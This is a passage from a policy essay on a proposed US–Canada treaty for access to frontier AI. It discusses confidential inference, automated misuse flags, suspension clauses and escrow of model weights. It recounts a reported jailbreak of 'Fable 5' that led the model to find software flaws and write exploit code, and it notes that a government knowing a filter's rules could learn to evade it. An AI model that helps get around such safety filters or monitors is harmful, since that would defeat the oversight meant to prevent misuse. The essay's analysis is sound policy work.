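Both companies have since looked for a compromise. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that automatically compares related queries while the content stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's machines but encrypted with the customer's keys. If the system finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced that customers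 could keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems check the traffic and send any flags directly to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to review them.

Until that system is ready, eligible customers can again have zero retention for some internal uses of Fable. But Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company may change or withdraw this arrangement. A ministry that relied on it would need the treaty to make it permanent.

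Anthropic developed its September plan with more than 100 customers, including large banks. The plan suits a bank, which wants to catch any employee or thief misusing its account. Under an access clause, the customer may itself be the offender. If Canada's signals intelligence agency used the model to plan an attack that the treaty forbids, a flag sent only to the Canadian government would go to the people who ordered the attack. OpenAI's version fits a treaty better because the provider learns that something has happened. But even the category of an alert can be revealing, since one marked "hacking, severe" from a defence ministry's account is useful intelligence about Canada.

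### Running a model on data the operator cannot see

These compromises still ask Canada to trust the company that runs the model and the checks. Confidential computing reduces that trust by having the chip itself keep the operator out. The sealed hardware that could protect an American company's weights from Canada relies on the same technique, and here it protects Canada's queries from the company. A query would go through these steps:

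1. When the machine starts, its processor sets up a protected area and encrypts the memory there with keys that the machine's operator never has. On recent Nvidia chips, the protection extends to the accelerator that runs the model and to the connections between accelerators.
2. The processor measures the software loaded into the protected area and signs the result. This signed proof of which software is running is called remote attestation. The signature can be traced back to the chip's manufacturer.
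3. The ministry's computer checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a program that Canadian experts have already examined. If the two differ, it sends nothing.
4. If they match, the ministry's computer encrypts the query with a key that only the protected area can use.
5. The approved program decrypts the query inside the protected area, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

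The provider can see that the ministry has sent a query, but it cannot read the three fallback positions in it. If an agency orders the provider to hand over the query, the provider can hand over only the encrypted version.

Keeping queries confidential in this way takes little computing power. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4 to 8% less text in this mode, with smaller losses for larger batches or longer inputs. On the newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1 to 3% with well-configured software. One model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight, because the chips encrypt what they send to each other. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but their result is plausible given what Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz found for the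 older chips.

With standard software settings, they found losses of 30 to 40%. In the earlier example of a provider with a million chips, Canada's essential services needed 30,000 at the daily peak. A 3% loss would raise that to about 30,900, and a 35% loss to about 46,200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also reports that a larger model can reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode. The treaty should therefore measure Canada's reserved share by the work the chips can do in confidential mode. Otherwise, a provider could use up much of the share through careless configuration.

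None of these tests checked whether the protection holds against an attacker. Researchers have published physical attacks on this kind of hardware. These generally require access to the machine. An ordinary hacker rarely has that access, but a host government can easily get it. The signatures also depend on American manufacturers, including Intel and Nvidia. If a US agency obtained a signing key, or made a manufacturer sign a false proof, a machine that was copying everything could pass the ministry's check.

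Mistakes are the more common danger. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes attacks in November 2026 on two smaller providers that use protected hardware. One had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the other had a flaw in the software inside the protected area. In a third service, four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed a weakness that could expose users' answers. Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to check whether it is safe. Canada's cybersecurity agency could do this more thoroughly than volunteers if the treaty gives it the right to read the code.

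The large companies are only beginning to offer this protection. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, which applies confidential computing to queries. A clause signed now would have to require a service that providers have not yet sold at scale.

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. But it turns each simple operation into an enormous calculation. THOR, a system presented in 2025, needed about ten minutes on one graphics chip to run a short text through BERT-base, a 2018 language model that has about 110 million parameters and doesn't write replies. The model that Asad and Grunseid tested is about 2,000 times larger, and a model that writes has to repeat much of the work for every token. Even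 a method a hundred times faster than THOR would need six seconds for one pass through BERT-base. The technique may suit a few small, very sensitive calculations, but a ministry can't use it to draft documents with a frontier model.

### Who may see a flagged query

Confidential computing keeps the provider from reading queries, but it would also hide misuse unless the protected area contained checks of its own. A treaty could allow automated checks there and limit what they report:

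> The Provider shall process Protected Queries only in a protected area whose software the Recipient State has verified. Automated checks in that area may report only the account, the rule concerned and the severity of a suspected breach. The Provider shall not change these checks without the treaty body's prior approval.

The limit on reporting matters because most flags may be false. If the ministry sends 100,000 queries a day and the filter wrongly flags one in a thousand, there will be 100 false alarms a day. If each flag released the full text, the provider would receive about 3,000 innocent diplomatic queries a month. Even with restricted reports, the provider can see the pattern of alerts and when the ministry is busy.

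Control over the checks is harder to settle. A provider that could change them freely could add a rule that flags any mention of softwood lumber. Canada will therefore want to read them, but a government that knows exactly what the filter looks for can learn to avoid it. The treaty body's experts could examine the checks in confidence and confirm that they look only for breaches of the treaty. The experts would have to work quickly, since a provider that discovers a new jailbreak may need to change its filter the same day. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists software updates and appeals among the problems with such designs.

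A category and a severity score will rarely prove a breach. The panel that decides disputed cases would sometimes need the text, and a neutral inspector could read it instead of the provider:

> The Recipient State shall keep Protected Queries for 30 days, encrypted under its own keys. If the panel needs the content of a flagged query, the Recipient State shall release it to an inspector who is a national of neither party. The inspector shall report only whether the query breaches this Agreement. If the Recipient State refuses to release the content, the panel may count the refusal as evidence of a breach.

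Canada could try to give the inspector a harmless query in place of the real one. To prevent this, the protected area can record a cryptographic fingerprint of each query when it arrives, and the inspector can check that the text Canada supplies matches the fingerprint. The fingerprint does not reveal the text to the provider.

The inspector learns the content of whatever Canada releases, and may be careless or work for someone else. An office that did this for 30 recipient states would be a target for intelligence services, so it should read queries on the recipient's premises and keep no copies. Even then, Canada would be reluctant to show an outsider its lumber positions because of a false alarm. The panel should first give the government a chance to answer the flag without releasing the text. If the panel still wants the text, it should have to explain why it needs it.

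Legal immunity for the machines offers a different kind of protection. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to create a "data embassy". Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a Luxembourg data centre so its government can keep working if an attack destroys the systems at home. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the Estonian area without permission. The two countries wrote a special agreement because the usual rules on embassies were not designed for servers.

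An access clause could give the same status to a Canadian installation in Ohio:

> The premises listed in Annex G, and all equipment, data and encryption keys in them, are inviolable. No authority of the Supplier State may enter or search them, collect signals from them, or obtain their contents through the Provider, without the Recipient State's consent.

Without the reference to signals, giving Canada exclusive control of the building might make some American spying easier to authorise. The Congressional Research Service explains that under American law the president can authorise some surveillance for up to a year without a court order, including the collection of technical intelligence from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls.

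The reference to the provider is needed because the Ohio installation would hold an American company's weights as well as Canada's data, whereas Estonia put only its own data in Luxembourg. The company will want remote access to update the model and to make sure nobody copies it. If its engineers can log in from California, the US government can order them to do so without sending anyone to Ohio. Immunity works much better if the machines also use confidential computing, which can keep the weights from Canada and the queries from the company.

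Placing the installation in a third country would make physical access harder for the United States, though the third country could then reach the machines. The American provider would still be subject to American orders. Covert spying would also remain possible despite immunity, as it does in ordinary embassies.

For most Canadian government work, the best arrangement is probably confidential computing with limited automated reports, and the inspector as a last resort. Immunity is worth adding if the machines are on American soil. But the lumber query shouldn't go to an American-hosted model under any of these arrangements, because the US government has the most to gain from reading it and is best placed to defeat the protection. The ministry can instead ask an open-weight model on its own machines. Raschka estimates that the best of these was about three months behind the closed models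 in December 2026, a small disadvantage compared with the risk of revealing Canada's fallback positions to the US government.

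## Writing the grounds and procedure for suspension

The draft duties to deliver a model and to reserve capacity both make an exception for suspensions that the treaty permits. If the treaty lets the United States suspend access whenever it sees fit, that exception cancels both duties. The US government has cut foreign users off from a frontier model once, in June 2026, so drafters can test any wording against that case.

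### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a well-known figure claimed on X the next day to have defeated Fable's safety controls. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had also found a way past them. When they prompted Fable in a particular way, it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

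According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, while a source told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Either way, a hospital in Toronto that used Fable would have lost access on a Friday evening without warning.

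Allied governments fared no better than other foreign customers. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The British government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption. A source quoted in the Telegraph gave Britain "zero chance", according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The New York Post, in *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), quoted an official who called any exemption "completely illogical". Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so the refusal is less certain than the order, though it fits what followed.

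Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that on 26 June Commerce let more than 100 institutions, all American, use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic was still working with the government at that point to restore Mythos to its foreign partners.

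### Two accounts of one jailbreak

The Trump administration said it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. David Sacks, its former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

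Anthropic replied the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the security concern. It later gave the same task to eight other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could write the same demonstration of an attack.

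That comparison is the best evidence either side has made public, because anyone with Amazon's prompts can repeat it, although Anthropic was testing its own product. The government's evidence is harder to assess. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the case for shutting the model down looks weak, although strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap.

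The two sides also disagree about what they said to each other before the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to senior officials several times, but Fortune's source said nobody had told the company about a national security threat. A written notice would have settled the disagreement.

A technical fix ended the dispute. A US official had told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could resolve it, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

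### The legal power and the missing standard

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department doesn't have to consult the public first, and Kessler said it doesn't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

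The letter's stated basis was much narrower than its effect. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military intelligence work in a defined group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, along with a power to place interim controls on emerging technology. It did not say what military intelligence work the models made possible, or why the restriction had to cover a British bank.

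It is disputed whether using a model over an API counts as an export, because the weights stay in the United States. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power. The government's best argument is probably that access lets foreign laboratories distil the model. The Harvard Law Review essay argues in response that the rules on release to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the order.

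Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible but calls the letter "standardless". Companies had no published test for what would lead to a shutdown or what would end one, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to write both tests. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that until Congress acts, the government can suspend their flagship products with little notice. Members of both parties raised similar concerns at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told a Republican member who questioned him that more regulation does not mean more national security.

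There are good reasons to let a government suspend a model quickly, at its own discretion, and explain afterwards. They don't justify never explaining, or keeping the model off for weeks before anyone outside the government has checked the evidence. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of civilian and military tool they exist to govern. A jailbreak can spread online within hours, and with a two-week notice period, attackers would know how long they had to use it. Some evidence comes from secret sources, and nobody can list every future danger in advance. Anthropic also says governments should be able to block unsafe deployments.

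### What treaty law already allows

If a treaty has no suspension clause, general international law supplies some of the missing rules. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party to a bilateral treaty suspend it, in whole or in part, after a material breach by the other. In a treaty with more parties, a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the state in breach. A state commits a material breach if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, or repudiates the treaty without legal grounds. The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

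Article 60 would not have covered the June order, because a flaw in an American company's safeguards is not a breach by Canada. The United States could have invoked the article only if Canada had breached the treaty, for example if a Canadian government laboratory had trained a model above the agreed limit.

If the United States cut off access without good grounds, Canada could invoke the same article and suspend its own restraint in return. But the United States might argue that the treaty's purpose is to prevent dangerous AI development and that access is a side benefit, so withholding it isn't a material breach. A sentence declaring the access clause essential to the treaty's object and purpose can prevent this argument. Even then, the remedy is slow because the convention normally requires three months' notice, and letting Canada train its own model would not restore service to a hospital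 that had lost it.

Trade agreements have security exceptions, which don't depend on a breach. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, including trade in arms and military supplies and "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel, hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, decided that it could check whether such an emergency existed. The United States maintains that each state judges this for itself, and it rejected panel rulings in 2022 that its steel and aluminium tariffs did not meet the exception's conditions.

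The security exception in the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada favours the supplier even more, because it does not list the circumstances in which a party may invoke it. If negotiators copied that wording into an access treaty, the United States could justify the June order by saying it considered the order necessary. The treaty should therefore make its article on suspension the only security exception.

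### Which grounds to allow

An open list of grounds for suspension, such as "reasons including safety and security", covers unforeseen dangers but also permits suspension for almost any reason. A closed list is better for Canada, and the United States can accept one that defines each ground by the harm involved rather than by a particular technical cause. Three grounds are probably enough: breach, a safety defect and national security.

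Before any penalty for breach, the expert panel proposed for misuse cases would have decided whether a violation occurred and who committed it. The penalty should depend on the offender. A mining company that used its account to distil the model would lose the account, and a ministry that did so would lose access for a fixed period. The United States could suspend service to Canada as a whole only if the Canadian government had organised the breach or knowingly allowed it, and even then hospitals should keep access. Revocation, which is permanent, makes sense only if Canada has broken the restraint itself and refuses to stop. The two states no longer have a bargain at that point, so Canada's promise should end along with its access.

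A safety defect is harder to define. "The model has been jailbroken" won't do, because Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant. By its account, applying the June standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
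- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort it takes to use
- how easily others can find it.

The comparison with existing tools matters most for a treaty, because switching off one model protects nobody if eight others can do the same thing. The treaty should therefore allow suspension only if the defect gives users substantially more power to cause serious harm than other available models do. If several models share a dangerous defect, the supplier should have to suspend all of them.

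An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, so a suspension for a defect in the model should cover American users too. The United States could answer that it knows and can police the 100 or so institutions it readmitted on 26 June. That is a fair reason to restore vetted users early, but it also applies to Canadian power companies, which Canada can vet.

Equal treatment will matter more the next time access is suspended. The June order shut out Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners, and their complaints presumably helped to end it. According to HSF Kramer, an international law firm, Anthropic then updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and few American customers would have reason to object.

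Suppliers will insist on national security as a ground for suspension, and recipients will fear it. The clause can require the supplier to name the users or countries that pose the threat, so that it can't suspend accounts in Toronto over a concern about Russian military intelligence. The clause should also rule out commercial disputes and disputes between the supplier and its own companies, since a Canadian hospital has no part in these and shouldn't lose its service over them. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, and the two were in court. The administration said the order had nothing to do with that dispute, but the defence secretary publicly linked them.

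### Notice, review and continued service

Fourteen days' notice is reasonable when there is no emergency, since it gives a ministry time to test a substitute. In an emergency, the supplier should be able to suspend access at once and send written reasons within 24 hours. The NPT is a useful precedent because a withdrawing state must give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events behind its decision. A supplier suspending access to a model should also state what repair would end the suspension. Had this been required in June, Anthropic's engineers would have known from the first day what they had to fix.

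An emergency suspension should expire after seven days unless a reviewer extends it. Automatic expiry requires the side that holds the evidence to justify continuing the suspension. Without it, the United States could keep the model off and leave Canada to argue for restoring access.

The panel that hears misuse cases may take 46 days, which is far too long for a suspension. A suspension needs three experts on call who can run tests the day they get the case. To check a claimed defect, they would mostly repeat Anthropic's comparison by giving the same prompts to other models. They could examine secret evidence under the same conditions as in misuse cases.

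The United States is unlikely to let foreign experts overrule its president on national security. A compromise would let the panel decide whether the stated facts are true and whether the suspension goes further than they require, much as the trade panel did in 2019. If the panel finds against the United States, the suspension could continue, but the United States would owe compensation, and Canada could begin to set aside its restraint.

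Essential services need a remedy that works faster than a ruling. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes doesn't need the model's hacking abilities, so the provider could keep serving the hospital while refusing any request that involves code. This filter would be cruder than the one Anthropic eventually trained, but the provider could probably introduce it much sooner.

If that isn't safe enough, the provider can switch the hospital to an earlier model. Opus 4.8 was available throughout June, and Anthropic now sends it the requests that Fable's filter blocks. A fallback works only if the provider keeps the older model running and the hospital has already checked that model's summaries for errors. The clause should require both, along with enough chips to serve everyone who would switch at once. The chips that had been running Fable could in principle run the older model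 instead.

Network defenders also belong on the list of essential users. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the June restrictions. Chatham House argues that cutting off allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that countries need in a shared crisis. An older model is a poor substitute for defenders because they need the same abilities that a suspension for hacking risks is meant to block. They should regain access early, on the same terms as their American counterparts.

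The supplier state should pay compensation, because the provider loses revenue too. A fixed daily sum avoids years of argument about what a missing summary was worth. Suppose Canada spends $1 million a day on Fable, and the treaty requires the United States to pay three times that for every day of an unjustified suspension after the seventh. A repeat of the June suspension would cost the United States $36 million for the extra 12 days. That would help Canadian users pay for substitutes, but it would hardly deter the US government, which would care more about losing Canada's restraint, at least in a long suspension.

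### The June order under two clauses

A weak clause might read:

> The Supplier State may suspend access when it considers this necessary for safety or for its essential security interests. It shall inform the Recipient State as soon as practicable.

A strong one needs more text:

> 1. The Supplier State may suspend access only if (a) the panel has found a breach that permits suspension, (b) a defect in a Qualifying Model gives users substantially more power to cause serious harm than other available models do, or (c) identified users threaten the Supplier State's essential security. No other security exception applies.
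> 2. The Supplier State shall give 14 days' written notice of the ground, the evidence and the steps that would end the suspension. In an emergency, it may suspend access immediately and give this notice within 24 hours.
> 3. An emergency suspension ends after seven days unless the panel confirms the ground and finds that no narrower measure would be enough. If the Supplier State continues a suspension on the security ground without that confirmation, it shall pay the compensation in Annex H, and the Recipient State may suspend its restraint.
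> 4. A suspension for a defect shall apply equally to users in the Supplier State, and readmission shall follow the same criteria in both states. No suspension shall depend on a user's nationality.
> 5. During any suspension, the Supplier State shall ensure that the essential services in Annex I can use the most recent Qualifying Model that the suspension does not affect.

The table assumes that Canada and the United States had signed one of these texts before June and that the United States relied on a safety defect.

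| What happened | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 pm: Commerce orders access to end at once | Allowed | Allowed as an emergency |
| The order covers foreign nationals only | Allowed | A breach; it must cover Americans too |
| The Toronto hospital loses Fable that evening | It must find its own substitute | It moves to Opus 4.8 |
| The letter gives no details of the concern | Allowed | A breach from 5:21 pm on 13 June |
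| The suspension continues after 19 June | Allowed | Allowed only if the panel confirms it |
| 26 June: only American institutions regain Mythos | Allowed | A breach if comparable Canadian ones are still waiting |
| 30 June: Commerce lifts the controls | At a time the United States chooses | 11 days late, unless the panel had extended the suspension |

Under the weak clause, Canada would have had no grounds for complaint at any point. Its prime minister would have had to lobby for an exemption, as Britain's did, with nothing in the treaty to support the request.

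If the strong clause had been in force and obeyed, the hospital would have used a somewhat worse, older model for a week. The panel would have decided whether Fable came back on 19 June. Judging by Anthropic's test results, the suspension should have ended then, but the government may have had better evidence than it published. Canadian defenders who had Mythos would still have lost it for that week, because the clause lets a government suspend access before the panel rules. The older model would have been much less useful to them.

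The strong clause also can't make Anthropic disobey the Commerce Department. A company's contract with a Canadian hospital doesn't allow it to break American law, and a treaty might not protect it in an American court unless Congress has written the treaty into law. The United States therefore needs a statute that bars Commerce from using export controls against treaty users except on the agreed grounds. Without one, the company would probably have to comply first and sue afterwards, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on court review of government agencies. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Commerce kept its power to withdraw access even after it lifted the June controls.

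If Congress repealed that statute, or a president ignored it, the United States could not use its own law as an excuse under the Vienna Convention. Canada could claim compensation and set aside its own restraint, but neither would give the hospital access to Fable.

The access route could have mattered more than the wording. If the hospital had run Fable on sealed hardware, with a key that had at least 19 days left and that the provider could not cancel early, it would have kept the model throughout.

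## Protecting recipients against dependence on the supplier

Sealed hardware can carry a hospital through a suspension of a few weeks, but it would help much less if, ten years after Canada had closed its frontier programme, the United States threatened to end the service permanently. Canada would then find it hard to refuse whatever the United States wanted in return for continuing it.

### How the supplier's leverage grows

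Economists call this the hold-up problem. One party to a deal makes an investment that is worth much less outside the deal, and no contract can cover everything that happens afterwards. Once that party has invested, the other can demand better terms, up to the point where the investor would do better to walk away.

Canada's investment includes software that its ministries write around one model. They test the model's answers and teach staff to spot its usual mistakes, and they would have to repeat most of this work to switch to another. Canada also loses engineers who want to build frontier models, because they have to move to countries that still build them.

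The cost of starting again also rises. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If a competitive run costs $500 million when Canada signs, it would cost about $7 billion three years later at the slower rate and $21 billion at the faster one. Shortages of power and capital may slow this growth, though probably not enough to help Canada much.

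Older models get cheaper to match over the same period. The computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability halves about every eight months, so better training methods alone would let Canada match a $500 million model for about $22 million after three years. The supplier's leverage therefore comes mainly from its newest models and from the difficulty of moving existing programs to another model.

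Suppose moving every government program off the American models would cost Canada $50 million in the treaty's first year and $2 billion in its tenth (both figures are invented). In the tenth year, the United States could ask for concessions worth almost $2 billion, perhaps on lumber, and Canada would still lose less by agreeing than by leaving. Fixed terms on price, capacity and suspension reduce this leverage, but they can't cover products that nobody has thought of yet. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as one condition of getting American AI technology.

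Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that sharing AI's benefits can reproduce dependency, and favor arrangements that don't rely too heavily on the United States or China. American companies depend on foreign customers to some extent, which gives them a reason to oppose a cut-off, but the June order showed that the US government can overrule them.

### What governments did after the June cut-off

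Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). In Dublin he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Canada thus wanted better access to American models while also depending on them less.

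The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology sovereignty at the European Commission, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). India's government asked its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, citing The Economic Times). The findings would feed into either a new programme or a larger version of the IndiaAI Mission, which already had 10,372 crore rupees and more than 38,000 chips.

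Much of the money governments pointed to predated the order. The European Commission had published its technology sovereignty package on 3 June. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade and to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years, although the Commission had not settled the financing. The package's procurement rules were modest, with only about 10% of cloud contracts to carry a strong European sovereignty standard. Earlier in June, Canada had announced its plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies, and Britain had begun investing £500 million in domestic AI firms in April.

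This spending buys less independence than the totals suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that replaces an American cloud service with its own data centre often fills it with American chips.

Governments also asked Washington for access. At the G7 summit in mid-June, delegates and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed an exemption for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The leaders' closing statement promised closer cooperation on AI's risks and opportunities (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026). Their lunch with the heads of the leading AI companies produced nothing binding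 (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026).

Even if the request had succeeded, the United States could have withdrawn the exception as easily as it gave it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend standing assurances like those that governments negotiate for energy: published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies, and remedies. The strong suspension clause would provide most of these. But they also note that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems, even though most European governments were American allies. A recipient will probably want some protection that it physically holds, whatever assurances the treaty contains.

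### Suppliers from rival blocs

A second supplier is the simplest protection, provided one order can't stop both. In June, companies that used Fable through different cloud platforms all lost it at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic. A contract with OpenAI would have kept them working, but not if the order had applied to every American company.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, to keep an open-weight model at home as a fallback, and to practise switching. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly tells the country's national security agencies to draw on models from diverse suppliers. The United States would therefore find it awkward to object when Canada does the same.

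In practice, the other bloc is China, and its security laws make downloadable models more useful to Canada than services hosted by Chinese companies. Leicht told Axios that the downloadable models would be an attractive back-up for some applications. But in July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models, and China could stop its companies from publishing the next generation. Canada should store the weights while it can rather than rely on a website to host them.

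A stored model is useless without chips to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for its Kimi K3 model. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an Nvidia H100, these would cost about $2 million, but a single installation could serve only a small part of a country. In the earlier invented example, Canada's essential services needed 30,000 chips at the daily peak, which would cost about $940 million at that price. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running models at home for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A $94 million reserve of chips would cover a tenth of Canada's peak, so the country would have to decide in advance which emergency departments and power companies would get priority.

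A single sentence in the treaty can forbid the supplier from making access conditional on the recipient refusing other countries' models. The United States could fairly ask for an exception where a Chinese model would run on the same machines as restricted American weights. It has much less reason to object to a hospital running a downloaded Chinese model on a computer with no outside connection.

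### Escrow and the nuclear fuel bank

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and hands it over if an agreed event occurs. For AI, the third party would hold a copy of the model weights and release it to Canada if the United States stopped supply in breach of the treaty. States that run nuclear power plants already have a reserve of this kind.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a bank of low-enriched uranium, the material for ordinary reactor fuel, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan. Its board approved the bank in 2010, and the last shipment arrived in December 2019. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that the bank holds 90 tonnes, typically enough for one full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor or three partial reloads. The IAEA estimates that this could power a large city for three years. Donors initially pledged $150 million to set up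 the bank and run it until 2036.

A state can draw on the bank only as a last resort, and the IAEA lists five conditions for doing so. An AI treaty would need to change three of them.

| Condition for releasing uranium | Equivalent for weights | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a power plant | The supplier has stopped service without a permitted suspension | Add a deadline, such as seven days |
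| The state cannot get fuel from the market, another state or elsewhere | The state cannot get a similar model elsewhere | Drop it, because the supplier could point to an open-weight model |
| The IAEA's latest report found no diversion of declared material | The latest inspection found no forbidden training | None |
| The IAEA's board is not considering any safeguards issue in that state | Nobody has an open complaint about the state's restraint | Require a finding of breach, or the supplier could file a complaint just before cutting supply |
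| The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement | The state accepts inspection of its large computing clusters | None |

The buyer also pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the plant, no state had requested uranium from the bank since it opened. This may be because the reserve discourages suppliers from cutting off buyers, or because the uranium market works well. Nobody has tested the release procedure in a crisis.

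Model weights are easier to store than uranium in some ways. The IAEA's uranium bank could refuel only one of the world's roughly 440 reactors, so it would have nothing left for a second state in trouble. One stored copy of a model can serve every recipient, because copying the weights doesn't use them up. The first uranium shipment took more than four weeks to reach the plant, and the IAEA needed transit agreements with Russia and China. An encrypted copy of the weights can be stored in Canada in advance, so that only the decryption key has to be sent later.

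Unlike stored uranium, a deposited model becomes obsolete as better ones are released. Raschka estimates that free models are only about three months behind the frontier, so a deposit that the provider refreshed every six months could be weaker than a model anybody can download. The provider should therefore deposit each new model within weeks of its release.

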